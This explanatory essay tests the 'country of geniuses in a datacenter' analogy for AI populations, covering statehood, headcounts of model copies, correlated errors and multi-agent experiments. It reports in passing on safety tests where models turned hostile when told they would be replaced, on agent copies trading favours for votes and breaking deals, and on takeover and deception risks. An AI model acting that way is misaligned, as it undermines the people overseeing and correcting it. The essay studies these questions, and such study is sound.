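# AI as a country: what the nation-state comparison gets right and wrong about AI populations

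## The "country of geniuses" and how to test a comparison

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" compares advanced AI to a nation-state. The geniuses are AI systems, and the datacenter is the building full of computers they run on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase in 2024. Journalists and policy writers have since used it to think about how a very large number of capable AI systems might affect governments, economies and the balance of power.

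The best-known version of the comparison comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asked readers to suppose that 50 million people, all of them "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. These people take ten cognitive steps for every one the rest of the world takes. The reader plays the national security adviser of a major state, who has to assess the newcomers and respond. Amodei expected a competent official to report "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

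An adviser who accepts the comparison will turn to the methods governments use with foreign countries, such as finding out their intentions, deterring them, signing treaties and setting terms of trade. Only some of these methods apply to AI. To tell which, one needs to know what the inhabitants of this country would be, what makes something a country, and how to check whether a conclusion about countries also holds for AI.

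### How the phrase changed

Amodei (2024) first used the phrase "country of geniuses" in *Machines of Loving Grace* to estimate how much good AI could do, not to discuss security. The phrase was shorthand for his definition of "powerful AI". Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it could run millions of instances, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, working separately or together.

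Amodei used the comparison to make a claim about research. He guessed that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thought this speedup had a limit, because even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and hardware to be built. His argument doesn't require a country in the political sense, and would apply equally to a very large university.

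The comparison became political in February 2025, when Anthropic said after a summit on AI in Paris that by 2030 at the latest, and possibly by 2026 or 2027, AI would be best compared to "an entirely new state" full of very clever people. The national security adviser became part of the comparison in January 2026. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, doubled the population to 100 million and assigned 10 million geniuses each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science.

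By June the geniuses plainly belong to somebody. Amodei describes AI there as the likely main source of military and economic power for any nation, and likens a nation with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The January adviser was looking at a foreign country. The June reader is looking at a workforce that some existing government commands. (In the same essay Amodei wants regulators to treat AI models like aircraft, which is another comparison altogether.)

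The numbers are illustrative, and it would be a mistake to rely on them. Amodei introduces the 50 million with the word "say". His speeds are not quite consistent either: AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed in the January definition, "hundreds of times faster" than humans in the thought experiment, and at ten times human speed in the adviser's country.

### Five worries about different countries

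Amodei gives the adviser five things to worry about. The table sets each beside the kind of country it assumes.

| Worry in the January 2026 essay | The country it assumes | Who decides what the country does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks: could it dominate the world by weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing? | One with goals of its own, perhaps hostile | The country itself |
| Misuse for destruction: could terrorists use some of its people? | An obedient one, "a country of mercenaries" | Whoever hires its people |
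| Misuse for seizing power: could a dictator or rogue company use it to dominate everyone else? | One that an existing power built and controls | That power |
| Economic disruption: could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth? | A peaceful one that takes part in world trade | Left open; it poses no security threat |
| Indirect effects: could rapid change destabilise the world? | Any of these, so long as it is productive | Left open |

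Amodei's five worries hold up well as a list of possibilities, even though some describe different kinds of country. A force of mercenaries who do whatever the customer asks differs from a hostile power with plans of its own, but his adviser does not yet know which kind of country has appeared and so should consider every kind. Several of the worries could also be true together, since a single AI model can work for thousands of customers at once, most of them harmless but a few not.

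Readers go wrong when they take a conclusion that fits one of these countries and apply it to another. Deterrence works on a country that has aims and something to lose. Threatening mercenaries who follow any instruction achieves little, so a sensible government would watch their customers instead. If a dictator controls the country, a government would need to deter the dictator. The peaceful trading country calls for tax and labour policy, where a defence ministry has little to contribute.

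Amodei's own remedies follow these lines, mostly treating AI as a product that companies make rather than as a foreign country. To reduce autonomy risks, he proposes training better character into the models, inspecting their internal workings, monitoring them in use, and passing laws that make developers disclose what they find. An adviser facing 50 million foreigners could not retrain their characters or look inside their heads. To prevent misuse for destruction, he wants guardrails, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous output. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. To prevent seizure of power, he wants to keep advanced chips from the Chinese Communist Party and put legal limits on what democracies do with AI at home.

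Amodei concedes that the analogy "is not perfect", because the geniuses' motives could lie anywhere from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien". This is a major concession, since who decides what the country does depends on those motives. But the caveat doesn't mention that the inhabitants would be copies, that a company would own them, or that they would run on machines inside another country. Amodei raises these issues elsewhere in the essay without adjusting the thought experiment to account for them: customers "rent" geniuses, a government might expropriate a datacenter along with the AIs in it, and training methods shared by the whole industry might fail in many systems at once.

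In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, agreeing with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei considers AI at the level of geniuses and then reasons as though progress mostly stopped there. This is a little harsh on Amodei, who does describe a loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next. But it is a fair criticism of the thought experiment, because the inhabitants of the adviser's country have fixed abilities, and a plan made for them could be out of date when the next model arrives.

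### Weights, instances and copies

An AI model of the kind Amodei has in mind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's responses closer to what the developer wants. The weights stay fixed after training ends. They are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy.

A model's weights do nothing until an operator loads them onto chips and starts a session with some text, such as instructions, a document or a question. The model computes its response a small piece at a time from the weights and the text so far, which serves as its working memory. Each running session is an instance.

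Suppose a company runs a single model for three customers. One instance drafts a lease, another looks for a bug in accounting software, and a third plans a chemistry experiment. All three are copies running on the same weights, but the instance drafting the lease has no information about the bug unless a person or program sends it a message. When its session closes, that instance is gone and the weights are unchanged. The company could start a thousand more sessions that afternoon if it had enough chips.

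The AI population is all the instances running at a given time, whether of one model or many. Amodei's "millions of instances" are copies of a single model, though he adds that developers might fine-tune some subpopulations for particular tasks. Fine-tuning is additional training that changes the model's weights, so the instances in a fine-tuned group are copies of one another but no longer copies of the rest.

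So a country of 50 million geniuses could be 50 million sessions running on one set of weights, or on a few dozen sets. Human countries have nothing like this, and it is not obvious whether a session or a set of weights corresponds to a citizen. Sessions seem the natural unit for counting workers, but the number of sets of weights may be a better estimate of how many independent opinions the country has.

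### What makes something a state

The usual legal definition of a state comes from Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (International Conference of American States, 1933), which lists four qualifications: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by 2016, but lawyers elsewhere use the same four criteria.

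The legal marks of statehood are useful here, even though Amodei does not claim that a datacenter would meet them, because much of what governments believe about other countries depends on them. A permanent population means that a country has people whose loyalties last and whose deaths its leaders may want to avoid. A territory means that others know where the country is and can defend, invade or blockade it. A government gives foreigners someone who can receive their demands and keep or break promises, and the capacity for foreign relations allows those promises to be treaties. Where an AI population lacks one of these marks, the beliefs that depend on that mark need other support.

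The Montevideo Convention also gives states rights. Under the convention, a state exists politically whether or not other states recognise it, though a rival school of lawyers holds that recognition creates a state. A state's rights do not depend on its power, and no other state may intervene in its internal or external affairs. These rights go with sovereignty, which is final authority over a territory and its people. If an AI population were literally a country, a developer that retrained its own model would be intervening in the affairs of a foreign state. Amodei does not draw this conclusion. In proposing remedies, he assumes that developers may retrain, inspect and correct their models as they see fit, and that governments may tell developers what to do.

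### Testing an inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form that arguments from comparison share. A familiar thing, the source, resembles a less familiar thing, the target, in certain known ways. The source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Good and bad arguments both take this form, and nobody has found a mechanical rule for telling them apart.

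A resemblance supports a conclusion only if it is relevant to that conclusion, so counting resemblances is not enough to test a comparison. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might hold living creatures because they resemble the Earth: they go round the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Ten more such resemblances would have helped his argument very little unless they had something to do with what keeps creatures alive. Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, gave an absurd example. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

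What carries an argument from comparison is a connection inside the source between the shared features and the conclusion. Mary Hesse, another philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that the connection should be causal, and that nothing essential to it should be known to be missing from the target. For countries and AI populations her two conditions come to three questions:

1. Which feature of countries produces the conclusion?
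2. Do AI populations have that feature?
3. Does any known difference between countries and AI populations defeat the conclusion anyway?

A conclusion that passes all three is a licensed inference. It holds for AI because AI has the feature that produces it, so the argument would work just as well without the word "country".

Amodei's original claim, that a country of geniuses would speed up discovery, is an easy first case. It depends on a large number of capable people working at the same time on problems that can be solved independently, and not on flags, borders or governments. Amodei argues that biology is full of such problems, since many of its discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. He adds that a small number of researchers make the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also could have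 come years sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

If powerful AI as Amodei defines it exists, AI populations have the feature, because instances of it can do skilled intellectual work in parallel.

Slow experiments hold up human geniuses as much as AI ones, so they are not a difference between the two, and they are part of Amodei's reason for guessing at a tenfold speed-up and doubting a hundredfold one. AI instances lack bodies, but they can direct laboratory robots and human assistants, so this slows the work but doesn't stop it. Their shared weights are a more serious difference. A million biologists have a million different educations and sets of hunches, but a million copies may have something closer to one, so the last hundred thousand copies may add fewer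 new ideas than the last hundred thousand people would. The inference still holds, but for a smaller speed-up, and it is hard to estimate how much smaller.

One could object that Hesse's causal condition is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve resemblances between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He was right, though he could not have said which shared feature caused the attraction. But he was asking only for a trial: "Let the experiment be made." A comparison can justify looking into an idea even when the evidence is fairly thin, and much of what Amodei wants is for people to pay attention. He calls the January essay an attempt "to jolt people awake". A loose comparison with a country is enough to conclude that governments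 ought to pay attention, but not that AI populations will bargain, form alliances or go to war as states do. An adviser about to spend money on the second conclusion should insist on knowing what would cause AI populations to behave that way.

### Two senses of "mislead"

People who call a comparison misleading may mean that an inference drawn from it is invalid, or that it leads those who hear it to make worse decisions. Researchers can test the first claim by examining countries and AI systems, but to test the second they have to study the people who hear the comparison.

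A comparison's accuracy often doesn't match the quality of the decisions it leads to. An official who wrongly pictures an AI population as a foreign power might for that reason pay for better datacenter security, and be right to do so. A careful comparison can also be distorted when others repeat it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, covered the January essay for *Fortune* with the headline that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei had supposed a single such country, for the sake of argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) labeled the same passage "AI with nation-state power", which fits a hostile country or one controlled by a dictator better than it fits the peaceful trader. The headline and the label show that readers met a simpler and stronger claim than Amodei's, but not that anyone made a different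 decision because of it.

A comparison steered the work of some nineteenth-century physicists. They treated atoms as if they were tuning forks, and searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the frequency patterns that such vibrating objects produce. The analogy drew their attention to those patterns and away from others, but quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers keep producing data that fit it.

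Something similar could happen in government. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* distinguishes five stages at which metaphors help to shape a technology and the response to it, starting with innovation. So the word "country" could plausibly affect what officials do about AI. Experiments on metaphor, in which people face the same problem under different descriptions, could test how large the effect is and whether it makes officials' decisions worse.

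## Population: what a headcount of copies does and does not measure

Amodei's 50 million is a supposition, but one can estimate a headcount of roughly that kind from how companies train and run models. The chips that train a model can also run it, so the amount of computation they did in training gives a rough idea of how many copies they could run afterwards.

### From a training run to a headcount

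Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes more arithmetic because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which adds about 4N operations. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training run on D tokens.

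Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. In the time training took, the same chips could therefore generate about 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. The model's size cancels because training compute and compute per generated token both grow in proportion to it.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. Its chips could then generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or a little over 10 million a second. A person talking produces 3 or 4 tokens a second, so 10 a second is fairly generous for one worker. At that rate the chips support about a million workers.

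This figure is reliable to within a factor of ten at best. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, because each session produces its tokens one after another and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. An agent (an instance with tools and a task to carry out) also uses operations to read documents, and it may write pages of working before a one-line answer. Both of these lower the headcount. But companies now do a good deal of training by having models practise tasks, which the 6ND formula leaves out if D counts only the text the model was trained on. A company that trains this way has more chips than the formula implies, which raises the headcount. Instances can also run all week, so a million of them work as many hours as about four million people with 40-hour jobs.

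The calculation also assumes that the company uses its whole training cluster to run the finished model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes this, since the company would then have nowhere to train the next model. The magazine guesses, very roughly, that a company would use 60% of its computing power for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. If the cluster in the example is the 30%, customers would have two million AI workers. The company could have about 330,000 AI researchers if it used all the computing power set aside for experiments to run them.

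Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is on the order of a thousand times as much labour as a million workers supply in 100 days. The difference is mostly because Karnofsky used a forecast of a training run much larger than any company had then carried out. Amodei, by contrast, based his "millions of instances" on the clusters he expected to exist by about 2027.

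A sceptic may find a country-sized number suspiciously convenient, because a government could probably handle 50 thousand geniuses and could do nothing against 50 trillion. The reply is that the number follows from existing plans for computing power, and that a population of trillions would have to pass through the millions first. This seems right to me about the millions, but it doesn't establish the figure of 50 million, which Amodei himself doubled within five months, or how long the country-sized stage would last. If capacity tripled every year, a population of one million would reach 50 million in about three and a half years and a billion in a little over six.

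The AI population has no fixed size, even within a single afternoon. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage compares the amount of AI in a datacenter to water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. He points out that companies start and stop copies as demand changes, and that customers can pay for more or less thinking on each question. Anyone taking a census would have to decide how much thinking counts as one person.

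### Ten times faster, or hundreds

Chips produce a limited number of tokens a second, so running more workers means running each one more slowly. The chips in the example can run a million workers at 10 tokens a second or, very roughly, 100,000 workers at 100 tokens a second. If 10 tokens a second counts as human speed, 50 million workers at ten times human speed would need 5 billion tokens a second, nearly 500 times what those chips produce.

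The January essay gives two speeds, ten times human speed and hundreds of times, which imply very different countries. At ten times, 50 million geniuses do as much work as 500 million people, or about a seventh of the world's workforce. If a human government's cabinet takes a week to make a decision, the AI country has the equivalent of ten weeks to think about it. At two hundred times, the geniuses do the work of 10 billion people, more than are alive, and the same week gives them the equivalent of nearly four years. A government could respond to the slower country with quicker procedures and more staff, but it would have to settle its responses to the faster one in advance, because any meeting would come too late.

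Both speeds could be true of the same system. An instance that thinks 200 times as fast as a person still has to wait for programs to run, cultures to grow and people to reply. Suppose waiting makes up a tenth of the time a job takes a person. The instance can speed up only the other nine-tenths, so it finishes the job about 9.6 times as fast. Amodei allows for these delays but doesn't use them to connect his two figures. If this is what he means, the tenfold figure is an average over very different tasks. The country would be furthest ahead in mathematics, planning and writing software, and barely ahead in pouring concrete.

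### Fifty million workers and very few opinions

A million copies can draft a million leases for a company. But when a minister needs a single good judgement, such as whether a treaty is safe to sign, asking a million copies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the minister averages the estimates, the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for votes.) Averaging m independent estimates would give a variance of σ²/m, so the average of the n correlated estimates is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent ones. This is the advisers' effective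 number, and when r is above 0 it never exceeds 1/r, however large n becomes.

| Correlation between errors | 30 advisers count as | 1,000 advisers count as | 50 million advisers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | 50 million |
| 0.01 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in practice, yet it reduces a country to a hundred people.

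The effective number measures how tightly an average or a vote settles, but a vote can settle on the wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026) shows when this happens. If every voter is more likely right than wrong on every question, the majority of a large enough group still reaches the right answer, and correlation only slows this down. But if some questions mislead most voters at once, the majority gets those questions wrong however many copies vote.

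### How correlated language models are

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for copies. It tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of things that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The models worked in teams of up to thirty and gave 2.51 million answers before any team member saw another's answer. The study measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of one.

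The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and thirty answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered independently around the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

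The copies did not influence one another, and their answers to each question scattered independently around the model's typical answer, which was usually wrong. If the truth is 1,000 and a model's answers centre on 10,000, pooling the answers of a million copies will give a figure very close to 10,000. Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, which is a reason to doubt that agreement among AI advisers means they are right.

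These were small models, mostly under 15 billion parameters, with their extended reasoning switched off. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step or keeping only the best model from each family made the results slightly worse.

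People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, those figures imply human correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, so 50 million such people would count as between 6 and 12 independent people. Any number of models like Kohli's would count as at most about 3 independent models. On a single question, a human country therefore also has far fewer independent opinions than inhabitants, and its advantage over an AI population is much smaller than the headcounts suggest. The human figures may be too high, because Kohli treats the labellers' majority answer as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would not be counted.

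*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found signs that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, whereas random guessing would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Because more accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, the number of mistakes they share can fall even as a larger fraction of their mistakes match.

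Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants, using up to 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of their applicants. When 20 employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants got no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, a correlated failure that occurred without any coordination among employers.

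An organisation that knows errors are correlated can adjust for it, though the gains so far look modest. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Allowing for shared errors predicted the results better than assuming independence (an R² of 0.967 against 0.840). Setting the number of votes required according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, instead of using a simple majority, reduced losses by about 16%. Most of that reduction was possible even when assuming independence.

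### Why the labour survives

The effective number applies when somebody combines many answers to one question. Most work isn't like that, and when copies work on different tasks, the correlation between their errors doesn't reduce how much they get done.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows the difference between adding copies and adding evidence. In its experiment, copies of a small language model read invented company memos and estimated each company's revenue, which they had to piece together from other figures. When the copies all read the same memo, their reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. Bara then pooled their estimates as if they were independent and calculated ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32 reports on the same memo, because the extra reports added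 confidence but hardly any knowledge. When 16 copies read 16 memos, each with separate evidence about the same company, the ranges contained the true revenue 93% of the time, compared with 40% when 16 copies shared a single memo. This improvement came from the additional evidence, since the copies were no more different from one another than before.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports a larger example from September 2026, when Anthropic researchers set about 950 Claude agents to search a huge DNA database. In 21 hours the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, or about 210 per agent. They narrowed these to 20 candidates and described one new system, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Des agents Claude ont repéré un système enzymatique inédit* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, they put in nearly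 20,000 hours in total, about as many as one person would work full-time in ten years.

The 950 agents could divide the search without needing different opinions, and a million enzymes would have kept several thousand agents busy in the same way. This supports the claim that AI populations can get through enormous amounts of separable work. But because the agents share weights, if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of enzyme, every agent overlooks it in its own part of the database. Doubling the number of agents only finishes the same incomplete search sooner. Choosing 20 candidates out of 200,000 also took judgement, and the number of agents matters much less for that.

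What the run achieved is still uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a system with repeats like those of CRISPR, which the agents found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Nobody yet knows what the system does, and its novelty is in dispute. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude, though he didn't allege deliberate copying. The dispute over who had the idea doesn't change how much searching the agents did.

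Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, since a program can verify them line by line. On such problems, a population of copies needs only one success, because the failures can be thrown away. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some idea of how much a checker could help. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers were surely lucky guesses, since the test was multiple-choice, but a reliable checker could still have picked them out. No such checker exists for advice to a minister on whether to sign a treaty.

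### What a census would count

The headcount so far has been of instances, because instances do the work. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists six things that "the AI" might refer to, and the population varies greatly depending on which one is counted. For example, a company might run a large model and a small one from the same family, with 2 million sessions on the first and 8 million on the second, sell them through 40 products, and train both to present the same character.

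| Unit | The company's population | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Instance: one conversation or task | 10 million | How much work can go on at once |
| Scaffolded system: a model with its tools, instructions and memory | 40 | What the AI can reach and do |
| Weights | 2 | How many separate sources of error there are |
| Collective: all the instances of one set of weights | 2 | How many groups might act together |
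| Persona: the character users meet | 1 | Whom users believe they are dealing with |
| Lineage: a succession of related models | 1 | What carries on after the next release |

For people, these counts almost always match. Each person has one body, one memory, one character and one career, so a census-taker who counts bodies has counted the rest too. The paper cites a comparison to plants by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. Pando, a stand of aspens in Utah, has some 47,000 trunks and a single root system. A forester may treat it as many trees when felling timber and as one when treating a root disease.

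The choice of unit can affect what a model does. In some safety tests, researchers have provoked hostile behaviour by telling a model that a newer one was about to replace its weights. This is a threat to a system that identifies with its weights, but closer to growing older for one that identifies with its lineage. *The Artificial Self* reports experiments in which changing the identity a model was told to adopt could affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals. Models generally preferred coherent identities to incoherent ones, and different models tended to favour different units. How a model described its own nature also shifted with the assumptions of the person talking to it, even when the conversation was about something else.

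The preference for coherent identities may be weaker than it sounds. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reruns an identity-preference test with a contradictory version of each of six identity descriptions added, then repeats it on twelve different mixtures of coherent and contradictory descriptions. It concludes that contradictory identities can be stable too. The experiments suggest that the people who write a model's instructions partly decide which unit it treats as itself. An outside observer can't simply look up which unit that is. Whether copies that share an identity also share aims is a separate question, as is the weakness of a negotiator whose conversation the other side can rewind.

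The choice of unit would matter a great deal to any law that gave AI systems votes, quotas or shares. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant in a network pretends to be many, and Bara uses the term for reports that multiply without adding evidence. Under a rule of one vote per instance, an AI company could get the same effect with real instances, adding a million voters in an afternoon by starting more sessions. Counting sets of weights instead would slow the company only a little, since a short round of fine-tuning produces a new set.

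## Do copies have internal politics?

A company that can add a million AI voters in an afternoon gains most if they all vote the same way. Citizens of real countries rarely do, and they also form factions, fight elections and sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. Leaders can also lose office after failing abroad. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost his post within days of the Argentine surrender in June.

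Governments rely on other countries' internal politics when dealing with them. They cultivate an opposition party, wait for an election, or bet that a weak leader won't risk a war. Amodei's hypothetical national security adviser would want to know whether the country of geniuses offers any of these opportunities, or whether its inhabitants would all act together.

### Treating a state as one actor

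Even for human states, scholars disagree about how much internal politics matters. Treating a state as a unitary actor means reasoning as if it had one set of aims and made one decision. Kenneth Waltz did this deliberately in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He knew that governments quarrel internally, but he wanted to explain why very different states behave alike. He argued that no higher authority protects states, so democracies and dictatorships must both protect themselves, and both arm themselves and side against any state that grows too strong. The simplification works when external pressure outweighs internal disagreement.

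Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) showed how much we can miss by treating a state as a single actor. It explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways: as the choices of rational governments, as the output of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, yet the crews laid out the launch sites just as they did at home, without camouflage, and American analysts recognised the pattern from the air. A single planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have done that, but the second account explains it as the work of a missile force following its manual.

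Allison's second and third accounts don't require people to differ much. An air force chief and a finance minister would probably disagree about buying bombers even if they were twins, because their jobs give them different things to worry about. Copies of an AI model can also have different jobs, so they might disagree for the same reason.

### Do the same weights mean the same aims?

The case for treating an AI population as a unitary actor looks stronger than the case for treating any nation as one. The first step of the argument is that copies have the same aims because they run on the same weights, and the weights determine how a model responds. The second is that agents with the same aims will act together because they have nothing to fight over. If both steps hold, a million copies are more like one person in a million places than like a country.

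Copies of the same model can pursue opposing goals because they seldom work from the same text. For example, a buyer and a seller can each hire an instance to haggle over the price, and the two instances will push it in opposite directions. Instances may also belong to rival owners, and fine-tuned instances have different weights from the rest.

Copies with the same weights and identical instructions can still have conflicting interests. If an operator tells two copies to maximise their own earnings, "their own" refers to a different account for each copy.

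Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave groups of five agents an instruction of this kind. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% before the five shared it equally. Each token put in returns only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent earns most by giving nothing, while the group earns most if everyone gives everything. In many of the experiments, one agent was a manager who could punish and reward, and the group elected the manager every five rounds.

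When all five agents ran on the same model, something like politics appeared. When the manager received no salary, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 privately offered each other favours for votes about 20 times per 100 turns and copies of Qwen Plus did so 12 times, while copies of the other four models made no such offers. A salary of five tokens a round raised Qwen's rate to 26 and led copies of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok to make offers too, but copies of GPT-4o still made none. Across all the experiments, the agents kept 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

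Despite this dealing, the first elected manager stayed in office through all 27 elections among copies, although the voters split among several candidates. Groups that mixed different models replaced the manager in 4 of 48 elections. Seyedin and colleagues take this as a sign that groups need diversity to change their leaders. There were too few elections to establish that. If copies replaced managers at the same rate as mixed groups, 27 elections would still produce no change about one time in ten.

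Copies can also behave differently because they remember different amounts. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see. In one of its games, copies of Llama-4-Scout cooperated every time when they saw no history, less than 1% of the time when they saw one or two rounds, 99.3% of the time with three, and never with five. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model almost always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds it could see. These agents answered without reasoning first, which made them erratic, so models that reason before answering might vary less. But an AI population will contain instances at every stage of their tasks, and observing a new instance may not show how one that has worked for a week will behave.

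Copies do share the dispositions that training leaves in the weights. Two copies on opposite sides of a lawsuit argue for different verdicts, but if the model is prone to inventing precedents, both copies are. Qwen behaved rather like this in the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues. Its copies contributed nothing when left alone and contributed in most rounds under a manager, yet they broke their word about as often when everyone could see the punishments (21.4%) as when the punishments were anonymous (21.7%).

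The first step therefore fails for the aims that people assign to instances but holds much better for dispositions, which matter more for Amodei's autonomy risks. If training has left a model willing to deceive its owners, every copy has that willingness, including those assigned opposing aims.

### Why shared aims do not divide the work

Suppose two copies have exactly the same goal. They face two doors and succeed only if they choose different ones. If both are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and both see the same scene, they will choose the same door and fail every time, however intelligent or motivated they are. If each tosses its own coin to choose, they will succeed half the time.

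When n copies choose independently and evenly among n doors, the chance that they all choose differently falls as n grows. It is n!/nⁿ, which is 1/2 for two copies, 2/9 for three and about 1 in 2,800 for ten. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that no other shared set of probabilities gives independent copies a better chance.

Copies can solve this problem if they differ in some way and have a rule for using the difference. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace the problem to a 1980 proof by the computer scientist Dana Angluin that identical, anonymous processors cannot break a tie deterministically. They had each agent draw a random number and show it to the others, then used the resulting ranking to determine what each agent did. In the two-door game, this raised success from about 50% to 100%.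 Human twins wouldn't need random numbers because they already differ in birth order, so the elder could go left.

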